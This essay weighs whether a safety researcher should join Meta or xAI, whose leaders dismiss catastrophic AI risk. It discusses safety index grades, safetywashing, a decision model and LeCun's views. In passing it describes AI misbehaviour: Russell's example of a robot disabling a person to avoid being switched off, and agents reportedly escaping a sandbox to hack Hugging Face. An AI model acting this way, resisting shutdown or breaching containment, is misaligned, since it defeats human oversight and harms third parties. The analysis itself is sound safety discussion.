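# Taking safety roles at AI companies whose leaders dismiss catastrophic risk: Meta and xAI

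## The choice, and what it means for a leader to dismiss the risk

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and most of them employ people to look for ways those models could do harm. Some of these harms, such as fraud and abusive images, are already familiar, but the largest is hypothetical. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. Leaders of AI companies disagree about how big that chance is, and a few deny that it deserves attention.

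Suppose Meta or xAI offers a researcher a safety role, meaning a job or formal advisory post whose main task is to find or reduce the dangers of the company's models. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and makes the Muse models. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the chatbot Grok. The researcher thinks catastrophic risk is real, but she suspects that the company's leaders either disagree or will not let it slow them down.

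If she accepts, she may gain leverage, which is the power to change decisions, for example by delaying a release or requiring a test. She will probably also produce a credibility effect, which is the trust a company gains from regulators, recruits, investors or the public because safety people work there. The company can gain this trust even if it ignores their advice. Critics call this safetywashing, which means presenting work or staff as evidence of safety when they do little to reduce the danger. Trust is harmless if the company has earned it, so whether the credibility effect does harm depends on how much leverage the safety staff have.

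Outsiders mostly have to judge that from documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what results it accepts and what it does if a model exceeds those limits. A model card, or system card, is a report that a company publishes with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. Both give a safety team visible results, and producing them costs a company much less than postponing a launch.

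### The two companies in December 2026

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive. Under him, chief AI officer Alexandr Wang leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a twice-yearly report card on AI companies, and its latest evidence runs to 3 June 2026. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist and its best-known sceptic about catastrophic risk, left in November 2025, so an applicant who knows Meta mainly through his public arguments is somewhat out of date.

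Wang's position differs from LeCun's. Before joining Meta, he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, that superintelligence could help rogue actors engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta has emphasised catastrophic risk more in its communications since the 2025 reshuffle. But Wang's reasoning since he joined has been more commercial. He argued that people will not choose Meta's personal AI unless the company builds it responsibly, because it will know its user intimately. That is a reason to protect users' trust, but it may or may not extend to preventing harm to people who never use the product.

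xAI has changed its owner and its name in less than a year. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed it, and in June SpaceX listed its shares on the stock market. The AI unit officially became SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. Three months later Musk announced yet another name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Musk had set no date for the change when Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, covered it on 5 October. The older name, xAI, is still the one under which most of the company's safety record appears.

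The renaming matters little to the researcher, but the change in ownership matters more. Musk is still in charge, as chief executive of SpaceX, but a safety employee now works in one division of a listed company, and her presence might reassure public shareholders as well as others.

### Words, conduct and fatalism

Leaders can dismiss catastrophic AI risk in words, by publicly denying that it is real or worth acting on now, or in conduct, by running their company as if the risk did not matter, whatever they say. At Meta and xAI, the two kinds of dismissal largely do not go together.

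LeCun most clearly fits the first half of the definition. He denied the danger for years, and Meta published a safety framework while he was still its chief AI scientist. Zuckerberg has been milder. In a 2024 podcast interview that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he said it made sense to worry about bioweapons, and that he lay awake at the thought of an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI. He put deception by AI systems themselves among "longer-term theoretical risks", and said Meta focused more on the risks it could see today. His position still fits the second half of the definition, at least for loss of control, because he was saying that the problem could wait.

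Musk has done close to the reverse. The Future of Life Institute has gathered his statements, mostly from press reports, and they run over twelve years:

- In 2014 he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight.
- In September 2023 he told United States senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero".
- In October 2024, at a summit in Saudi Arabia, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 per cent.
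- In late 2025 he said: "Long-term, AI's gonna be in charge, to be totally frank, not humans."
- In spring 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he warned the jurors that AI "could kill us all".

The courtroom remark carries somewhat less weight because Musk was in litigation against a competitor when he made it. His other remarks are harder to explain as tactics, and the earliest predates xAI by nine years. In 2024 he also backed SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all opposed. Judging by his public statements, he is among the least dismissive leaders in the industry.

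But the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at Musk's company, xAI, and no current engagement with the danger he describes. xAI's safety framework sets numerical thresholds for a few risks, but the institute found no procedure that ties a breach of those thresholds to a decision about release. It names xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies whose commercial conduct diverges from their leaders' reassuring messages.

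Two things complicate the charge. First, neither company is uniformly the more careless. xAI has signed the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law, while Meta has declined to sign any of the code. Second, dismissal in conduct comes in degrees, and some of it occurs at companies with much better reputations. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), which reported that finding, suggests that the industry's voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had put anything durable in its place. A researcher therefore cannot sort employers into those that act on the risk and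 those that do not, and can only ask how far a given company's behaviour falls short of what its leaders say they believe.

A third attitude is fatalism, the view that the risk is real but precautions are pointless. In a lawsuit, Devin Kim, whom xAI dismissed, attributes a view of this kind to one of the company's co-founders. Musk's public statements, taken together, do not make him a fatalist, although his remark that AI will be in charge in the long run sounds somewhat fatalistic. He asks for regulation, supports a safety bill and puts the chance of a bad outcome at one in five or lower, so he presumably thinks precautions can do some good. A more charitable explanation for the gap at xAI is that Musk may expect others to build dangerous AI regardless, and may think that moving slowly would only give the lead to people he trusts less. This would explain the haste, but it explains the missing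 safety team less well, since a developer in a hurry can still hire people to test its models.

The researcher would have to persuade a leader differently depending on which of the three attitudes he holds. A leader who denies the danger might, in principle, change his mind when he sees a worrying test result. One who already talks of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of disaster accepts that the danger is real, so another alarming result may add little. He lacks the willingness to make sacrifices to reduce it, and a legal deadline or a formal power to block a release would probably do more than evidence. The researcher would need to convince a fatalist that some particular precaution works.

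### How outsiders grade the two companies

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It published the current edition of its index, which covers nine companies, in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, news reports, results on outside safety benchmarks and a survey sent to each company. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades, each in the domains that matched their expertise. They included Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

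The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good grade just by beating its rivals. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains into an overall score. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had the highest overall score.

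| | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade (score) | C+ (2.66) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D+ | D |
| Current harms | B- | D- | F |

Meta and xAI both had a D in the previous edition (winter 2025). Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh.

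Existential safety is the domain closest to catastrophic risk. It covers a company's published strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of the models its own staff use, its technical safety research and its support for outside researchers. Meta and xAI both failed. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that both had also earned some of the worst grades possible in the winter edition. Four other companies failed this time too, and Anthropic's D+ tied for the best mark. A researcher might turn down Meta for the top-rated company, but an expert on the panel judged even that company's plans for existential safety "sensible but entirely inadequate".

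The Future of Life Institute gave Meta and xAI the same F, though its findings on them were rather different. It found no existential safety strategy at Meta, but noted that the company had started to engage with the subject and that its framework now treats loss of control as a risk. At xAI, it saw early efforts and no sign that anyone had followed them up.

The index is a careful and useful comparison of what companies publish and commit to, but it gives a job-seeker a much weaker guide to what happens inside them. The institute concedes that companies control what they disclose, and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Meta returned the institute's survey, but xAI failed to do so for the first time since the index began, so an unknown part of xAI's fall may be due to its not responding. Similarly, "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team does not prove that no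 such team exists. Where a company does report on itself, the institute has to assume that the report is truthful.

Two of the 37 indicators also measure something other than safety. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a cause the institute supports. They can hardly account for an F, but a reader who disagrees with the institute's politics might reasonably disregard them.

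The grades are also a little out of date. Evidence collection ended before SpaceX's listing, and the review covered Grok 4.1 and the first Muse Spark. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that both companies had released successors, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1, by late July.

The index barely covers what the researcher most needs to know: whether the head of safety sees a launch plan in time to object, whether anyone has ever stopped a release, and what happened to the person who tried. The institute admits that its method may undervalue "crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture". The governance grades come closest to addressing these questions. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on paper, but reviewers marked the company down for "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and for suppressing dissent in other cases. Anyone who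 plans to join Meta and speak out if things go badly should read the contract with that in mind. xAI has published no whistleblowing policy and did not respond to the survey, so the reviewers had little to judge it by.

Finally, the index grades companies, while the researcher is deciding about one job. A company with an F might be one where a single competent person could introduce tests that nobody currently runs, or one where ten such people would change nothing. It is also impossible to work out from Meta's rise how much of it came from the safety staff and how much from new management or approaching legal deadlines.

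## The arguments for joining and for staying away

The case for joining starts from the fact that Meta and xAI have the money, chips and engineers to build their next models without any particular safety researcher, so the relevant comparison is between the company with her and the company without her. By that measure, a careless employer may be a better choice than a careful one, because she would have more mistakes to prevent. Even some of xAI's critics have encouraged safety researchers to work there for this reason.

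People have debated this question mostly in blog posts and their comments, with much more reasoning than data. Much of the debate concerns OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose leaders say they take catastrophic risk seriously. The arguments need some adjusting to apply to an employer whose leaders dismiss that risk.

### What a few people could do inside

Buck Shlegeris (2025) made the case for joining in some detail in *Ten people on the inside*. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they try to. He imagined an AI company that is in a hurry, bad at carrying out safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. Its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but do not take seriously the danger of misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers never intended. Ten of its employees do take that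 danger seriously.

Those ten could gather concrete evidence of danger to change minds, install safeguards that make it harder for a model to escape the company's control, and work towards a model that people could safely trust with more decisions. But they would have very little political capital, so Shlegeris says that whatever they build must use little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3 per cent. It must also require almost nothing of anyone else, because the company will remove a safeguard that slows another team's work. The ten keep their jobs as long as leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them. Even so, he thinks ten people would be "much better than zero" and could reduce the risk substantially.

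Outsiders cannot do some of this work. An independent researcher can test a model once it is on sale and publish the results, but only an employee can watch how it behaves while the company's own engineers use it, or ask for a change to the data before training starts. That gap might narrow. Legum (2026) reports in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the top companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models and training. Legum found it unclear how this would work in practice. A company whose leaders think the danger is exaggerated would presumably be slow to grant such access.

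Two readers raised practical objections in the comments under Shlegeris's post. One, drawing on experience at Google, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" the ten could do without making someone else's work harder. Large production systems are complicated, and even finding out how one works means interrupting the people who run it. The reader said a likely exception was reviewing records of how staff had already used a model, which would inconvenience people only slightly. The other reader warned that a company might keep its most dangerous project within a small trusted group, and might also decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them.

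Readers disputed the 3 per cent as well. Ten people among roughly a thousand researchers are 1 per cent of the headcount, and the reader with Google experience guessed that the company would allow them about 0.3 per cent, since it would regard their work as less useful than everyone else's. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people, a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. The reader thought 3 per cent would probably be more than this, and OpenAI did not keep its promise. A company whose leaders dismiss the danger is unlikely to give its safety staff more than OpenAI did, since OpenAI's leaders spoke about the danger publicly.

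The exact share may not matter much, because the sceptic agreed that a team could do useful work with 0.3 per cent. But the sceptic doubted that ten typical safety researchers would manage it. A defender of the scenario conceded that at least some of them would need persistence and political skill that are unusual in the field. An excellent researcher who hates meetings is probably a poor fit for such a team.

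A researcher contributes more where few others would do the same work, which strengthens the argument for joining a company with a dismissive leader. Shlegeris says his reasoning does not carry over to Anthropic, where many employees would already try to put sensible safeguards in place, and he usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. But a dismissive leader also makes the researcher's proposals less likely to be adopted. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes situations in which a measure's safety value has rather little to do with whether a company adopts it. In those situations, she would have to consider both how much each measure would improve safety and how likely her superiors are to tolerate it.

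At xAI this might steer her towards some safeguards and away from others. An unnamed former employee told The Verge that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model, as The Decoder reported in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. If this one person's account is right, Musk would resist anything that makes Grok refuse more requests, but he might not resist better protection against theft of the model or a log of what Grok does on internal systems.

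### Changing minds and informing the public

She might also change what her colleagues believe. One reader of Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024), a post that argues for staying away, commented that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge. A company will end up more worried if somebody there keeps making a persuasive case that AI could kill everyone. The same reader suspected that colleagues dismiss a safety specialist, whose job is to worry, more easily than a worried engineer. For anyone whose main aim is persuasion, that would favour an ordinary engineering job over a safety role, although the engineer also does more to speed the company up.

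But convergence also affects the newcomer. She would be one person among many, earning a high salary and working with capable people who may think the danger is remote, so her views might change before theirs do. The pressure to conform is probably stronger where the leader denies the risk, because she will have fewer allies. If the leader already admits the risk, as Musk did again in September 2026, according to Legum, she has little to persuade him of.

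Another argument for joining is that employees can warn people outside the company. They may be the only ones who know that a test went badly, or that nobody ran it, and they can tell a regulator, a court or a journalist. Critics doubt that this works well. A company can restrict its most sensitive information to senior staff, so a new recruit may never see it. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because she will lose her access afterwards, and this tempts her to wait for better evidence. A politician may also see nothing unusual in what alarms her.

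Ellen urged insiders to expose harms that were already happening, for example by revealing which copyrighted works were in the training data, rather than wait for a dependable sign of extinction risk. A reader answered that insiders had nothing to expose, because existing models posed no existential danger and everyone knew what the companies were trying to build. That answer is less convincing now. In June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a former xAI engineer sued, claiming that the company had illegally fired him after he raised safety concerns. The lawsuit puts his account on the public record but does not prove it.

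A leader who dismisses catastrophic risk probably strengthens the whistleblowing argument for joining more than any other. An employee has more to report, and fewer of her colleagues would act on a private warning. But the leader may also be quicker to fire her.

Resigning can also send a message, but only to a leader who is receptive to it. Legum thought that Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, partly inspired Amodei's essay calling for slower AI development. Amodei was already worried about the technology, though, and a leader who isn't might treat a resignation only as a position to fill.

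### The case for staying away

The strictest critics tell engineers never to work at a frontier AI company. They reason that these companies mainly produce more capable AI and that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so every extra talented employee brings the danger closer. They include safety roles because companies put safety research to commercial use. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers regard it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models into chatbots that the public wanted to use. Ellen adds that managers can make a safety researcher choose between doing work she never signed up for and losing her job.

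Defenders reply that an honest model is a better product than a deceptive one, so useful safety work will nearly always help the business a little. They would judge a project by how much it improves safety relative to capability. Some safeguards do very well on that measure. For example, monitoring how employees use a model does hardly anything to make the next model more powerful.

The critics' argument is stronger when a company's leaders dismiss catastrophic risk. A manager who sees no value in safety for its own sake has only commercial reasons to fund it, so the safety work that continues will tend to be work that helps sell the product. One of Shlegeris's readers suggested building safeguards that also improve the product, such as a tool that catches jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Almost any company would probably approve such a tool, but it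 would do less about a model that misbehaves without anyone prompting it to.

The availability of other jobs also supports the strict view. A researcher good enough for Meta or xAI could probably find work at a government institute, independent testing group or policy organisation, since all of these employ people with her skills. She could then criticise both companies freely.

### Safetywashing

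Her work could also do harm by reassuring people, however good it is. That argument has four steps:

1. An AI company needs investors, recruits, customers and regulators to go on tolerating what it does.
2. Most of them cannot inspect its models, so they judge its safety by what they see and hear.
3. A safety team makes the company look much safer and makes it only slightly safer.
4. Outsiders therefore press less hard for restrictions, which would have reduced the danger more than the team does.

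Ellen says that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and market its products to consumers.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Ellen believes that nobody can invent general safety methods fast enough to keep up while companies keep enlarging their models and connecting them to more of the world, so he thinks the team's real contribution is close to zero and nearly all the reassurance is false. Someone who thinks imperfect safeguards could hold long enough to be useful will rate the contribution higher, and can reject his conclusion while agreeing with everything he says about public relations. The fourth step is also doubtful, because it requires that serious restrictions be achievable and that a company without a safety team would bring them closer.

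Some researchers think the worry about improving a company's image is exaggerated, because extinction risk strikes most people as strange and working on it earns little goodwill. A company that only wants to look responsible can get more approval for its money from parental controls or a promise about bias than from research on AI takeover. Others answer that a small audience does care about extinction, including engineers whom AI companies badly want to hire and people with influence over policy. Both points seem right, which suggests that a safety researcher would do almost nothing for her employer's reputation with the general public, but might improve it considerably among a small number of people who matter to the company.

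It is also unclear whether outsiders can tell a good safety team from a weak one. If they can't, the company gets credit just for having a team, and another competent member adds little to that credit. Her work could even make the company look worse if she tested its models' capabilities honestly and the company published the results.

No survey or experiment appears to have measured whether a company's safety staff raise public trust in it, or whether that trust weakens support for regulation, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess. A researcher could test this fairly easily by describing the same company to two groups, mentioning a safety team to only one, and asking both how strictly the government should regulate it.

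The strongest reply to the safetywashing argument is that if the researcher turns the job down, someone else will take it, and the company can point to that person instead. One of Ellen's readers thought the safetywashing would still happen, "just marginally less effectively".

Ellen answers that people should decide together. If safety researchers as a community refused these jobs, and career advisers stopped recommending them, the refusal would itself warn the public. He would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs", presumably because they would reassure nobody. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) A boycott like this only works if nearly everyone keeps to it, because a company has few safety posts to fill. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose job board Ellen had criticised, declined to take part.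 It told him that a job at one of these companies, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers.

That exchange was about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. People who give such advice often recommend choosing an employer that acknowledges the danger and has a team working on it. Going by the Future of Life Institute's evidence, xAI would not meet the second condition.

Dismissive leaders can make the credibility effect larger or smaller. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that, after xAI's safety staff left, Musk responded that safety teams are powerless and fake and serve only to reassure outsiders, and that safety is everyone's job at xAI. An employer who says this publicly loses much of the reassurance a safety hire could give outsiders, and signals to applicants that they would have little power.

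The effect could grow again if Musk's tone changes. By September 2026 he had joined other executives in calling on the industry to prioritise safety, and SpaceX had public shareholders. Employing a respected researcher might make that call look more sincere than it is. Meta has talked more about catastrophic risk since its 2025 reshuffle, so it would probably benefit more from her reputation than xAI, whose owner mocks safety teams.

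Safety may also be losing its commercial value across the industry. *AI safety has 12 months left* argues that companies that put speed first captured the market as users rebelled against preachy models, and that safety went from a selling point to an obstacle. If so, a safety hire lends the company less credibility. She also has less chance of influencing it, because a company that gains nothing from its safety team has one less reason to keep it.

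### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. The numbers in it are purely illustrative and the units are arbitrary.

Let *p* be the chance that the researcher gains leverage, and *b* the benefit if she does. Let *q* be the share of that benefit which a replacement would not have delivered. Let *c* be the harm from the credibility she adds, and *a* the harm from the faster progress she causes, both measured against the same replacement. Joining does more good than harm if *p* × *q* × *b* is larger than *c* + *a*, so she breaks even when

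*p* = (*c* + *a*) / (*q* × *b*).

With *b* = 10, *q* = 0.5, *c* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 divided by 5, or 6 per cent. If the replacement would give the company the same credibility, *c* is 0 and the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

Both results look encouragingly low, but they follow from the assumption that leverage is worth fifty times as much as the credibility harm. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

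| Illustrative case | Change from the starting case | Chance of leverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | None | 6% |
| Replacement lends the same credibility | *c* = 0 | 2% |
| Researcher is famous and reassures more people | *c* = 1 | 22% |
| Replacement would achieve nearly as much | *q* = 0.1 | 30% |
| Researcher gives up useful work elsewhere | Add 0.5 to the harms | 16% |

The last row accounts for the good she could do in another job, which the basic formula omits. Anyone who fully accepts Ellen's argument would go further and set *c* above 5, and then even certain leverage would not be enough.

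The credibility she lends the company arguably does no harm if she succeeds, because the company will then have earned it. Counting that harm only when she fails changes the denominator to *q* × *b* + *c* and the starting threshold to 5.8 per cent, a small enough change that the simpler formula will do.

A dismissive leader lowers *p*. He probably also raises *q*, because fewer safety-minded people apply to work for him and the replacement would be less committed. If *q* rose to 0.8, the chance she needs would fall from 6 per cent to just under 4. He therefore reduces both the chance she has and the chance she needs, and her decision depends on which falls further. The benefit *b* also varies with the company's technical success, since safeguards on a model that lags behind presumably prevent less harm. Grok has failed to catch up with its rivals, and frustration at this reportedly contributed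 to the founders' departures from xAI, according to The Decoder.

She can start before settling the matter, because she can leave later. Suppose she gives herself a 10 per cent chance of having leverage. If she has it, she has a 70 per cent chance of seeing a decision change within a year. If she lacks it, the chance is 10 per cent, because companies also change their plans for other reasons. After a year with no change, her estimate of having leverage should fall below 4 per cent, which is under the 6 per cent line, and she should leave. If she has seen a change, it should rise to about 44 per cent. Because a well-paid employee can easily find reasons to stay another year, she would be wise to write down beforehand what would count as a change.

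### Signs of influence and signs of borrowed credibility

The most convincing sign that safety staff have influence is that the company postpones a launch or removes a feature because of a safety finding. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" (Fortune, 2025). Marks works for a competitor, but his complaint that outsiders could not tell which tests xAI had run was fair. Without a report, they also could not tell whether anyone at xAI had argued for a delay and lost. Publishing a report with the next release would be an improvement, but only weak evidence that safety staff have influence.

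Binding rules are harder to fake if they specify which test result stops a release and who may overrule it. But the company can still rewrite them, as several companies have done with their pledges to pause, so a rule becomes much more credible once the company has given something up to follow it. Resources are easier to check from inside the company than from outside. The researcher can ask how much computing power the safety team received last quarter, and whether it can test a model before the launch date is fixed.

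Anyone can see whether safety staff stay, but this is difficult to interpret. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, announced his departure in February 2026 with a post thanking Musk. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that another co-founder and at least six other researchers left within a few weeks of him. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave reasons that included a lack of safety standards, and The Decoder reported that one of them had told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Long service can also mislead, because generous pay keeps people in jobs where they have no influence. Whether safety staff leave faster than their colleagues, and what they say once they are free to talk, is more informative.

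A safety team can have influence that the public never sees. Shlegeris recommends safeguards that hardly anyone notices, so a team could succeed on his terms without delaying any release. Seeing no sign of influence is therefore weaker evidence of its absence for an outsider than for an employee.

The credibility effect shows when a company cites its safety staff or their papers but doesn't change its decisions. These mentions are most likely to appear in investor filings, testimony to legislators, recruitment pages and launch announcements. A mention alone proves nothing, because a company with a powerful safety team would advertise it too. Repeated mentions count against the company if, over a year or two, it delays no launches, tightens no thresholds and gives the team no more computing power.

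## Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply worried about where AI is heading, but LeCun is not, and he argued his view in interviews, talks and social media posts throughout his years at Meta. His opinions only partly guided the company, because he had much more say over research and public argument than over products. A safety researcher who considered joining Meta in those years might have overestimated his influence.

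### Why he thinks AI will stay under control

LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that the idea of AI as an existential risk was "preposterous". His main reason was that "the desire to dominate is not correlated with intelligence at all", and he gave himself as an example of a good problem-solver who does not want to be anyone's boss. His interviewer, Billy Perrigo, objected that the people who want to dominate are the ones who end up in power. This is a fair objection, because in a world with many AI systems only a few would need to seek control. LeCun answered that evolution gave humans the urge to dominate, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

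Stuart Russell had already argued, in a 2019 Facebook discussion that Parlons Futur reproduces, that a robot could have reason to disable a person without any such urge. In his example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a probability ε that a person will switch it off first. If the robot ignores the person, its expected reward is 1 − ε. If it can disable the person, but doing so reduces its reward by *k*, its expected reward is 1 − *k*. It therefore does better by disabling the person whenever *k* is smaller than ε, and if *k* is zero, any chance of being switched off is enough. Russell wrote that the robot has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct, only the aim of fetching the coffee.

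When Bengio asked him to respond, LeCun recognised the argument as "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals will all find it useful to survive and gain power. He replied that only incompetent designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add more safeguards if it misbehaved. In the coffee example, designers could add a penalty *d* for disabling anyone, and the robot would leave the person alone as long as *k* + *d* is larger than ε. LeCun is right that this solves the toy problem, but in a real system designers would have to penalise every way of interfering with people, including ways that a machine cleverer than they are might discover later. LeCun expects engineers to find and close such gaps as they go, while Russell wants a theory that rules them out beforehand.

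Since leaving Google in 2023, Hinton has argued, much as Russell does, that a system that can set its own subgoals has a reason to seek control, because control helps with almost any goal. In a public debate with LeCun the same year, Bengio defended the weaker claim that the danger is serious enough to work on now. Showing that machines lack an urge to dominate does not refute Bengio's claim, which requires only a modest chance that LeCun is wrong.

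LeCun also compares AI with jet engines. In a 2024 podcast interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he argued that engineers made jet engines safe by refining the designs over decades, until people could cross oceans on two engines, and not by discovering a general principle. He expects AI to become reliable in the same way. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) writes in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun went further at a press event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, saying that developing AI is safer than building jets if proper safety standards are in place. He also said that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI improves gradually and in many fields.

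The comparison with jet engines works only if early failures are small enough to learn from. A jet engine that fails in testing does not hide the fault or copy itself elsewhere, and a crash kills hundreds of people at most. If AI progress is as gradual as LeCun thinks, engineers should see many minor accidents before a major one. Some accidents have already happened, and LeCun finds them reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that incidents like this were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes meant to contain the agents were "leaky and horribly designed".

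He may well be right about the sandboxes. But he also said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If so, they attacked another company to carry out an assigned task, without any wish to dominate, which is close to what Russell predicted.

### The design he proposed and his case against language models

LeCun's own proposal for safe AI is a design he calls objective-driven AI. Best of AI summarises a Wired interview in which he described it as including guardrails against dangerous outcomes, and he set out much of the architecture in a 2022 position paper. The system has a world model, which predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. Before acting, it imagines many sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

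total cost = *C* + *G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₙ

*C* measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of completing the task. Each *G* is a guardrail, a penalty that rises if the plan would, for example, hurt somebody. The designers set the guardrails, and the system cannot change them. LeCun thinks this design is safer than a language model, which learns from examples to avoid bad answers but may still give one in response to a clever prompt.

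The design has that advantage, but it depends on two things that nobody has shown how to guarantee. The world model has to predict harm correctly, even in new situations, and somebody has to express "do not hurt people" as a quantity that a computer can calculate. A planner that searches thoroughly for plans that score well on its objective will also tend to find cases where the guardrail as written differs from what was intended.

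He is more dismissive of language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In talks from 2023 he argued that their errors compound. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 per cent, that probability is 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but he assumed that a model cannot go back and correct a mistake, and current models often do.

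Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July 2026. Four months later, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, with the company's Claude model. LeCun had partly allowed for such results, saying in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. These exceptions raise a safety concern because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A model could therefore speed up the development of its successors even if it lacked a toddler's grasp of the physical world.

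The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan shares LeCun's scepticism about takeover. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that letting it dominate public debate is very harmful. But he mainly objects to the effect of such talk on young people and on technology, so his view adds little to LeCun's technical case.

### What he controlled at Meta

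LeCun founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013, when the company was still called Facebook. He shaped what the lab studied, attracted scientists who wanted to publish their work, and became the public face of Meta's AI, though he gave up day-to-day management in 2018.

Open release is the clearest case of LeCun's influence on company policy. In early 2023, Meta was deciding whether to share LLaMA, its first major language model, with outsiders, despite fears that criminals and foreign adversaries would use it. Zuckerberg agreed with LeCun that Meta should release the model, according to GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up*. The decision mattered for safety because once other people have copies of a model, they can remove its safeguards and the company cannot recall it. But open release suited Meta anyway. The company wanted talent and attention, and Zuckerberg said its business did not rely on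 selling access to AI models (Fortune, 2025).

He had less success with products. Fast Company Middle East reports that he often saw the company resist releasing its AI technology because it feared lawsuits and public backlash. In November 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism, and less than two weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. LeCun's lack of worry about extinction evidently did not make Meta reckless with releases in that period. A safety researcher could have appealed to the company's concerns about lawsuits and its reputation without mentioning extinction.

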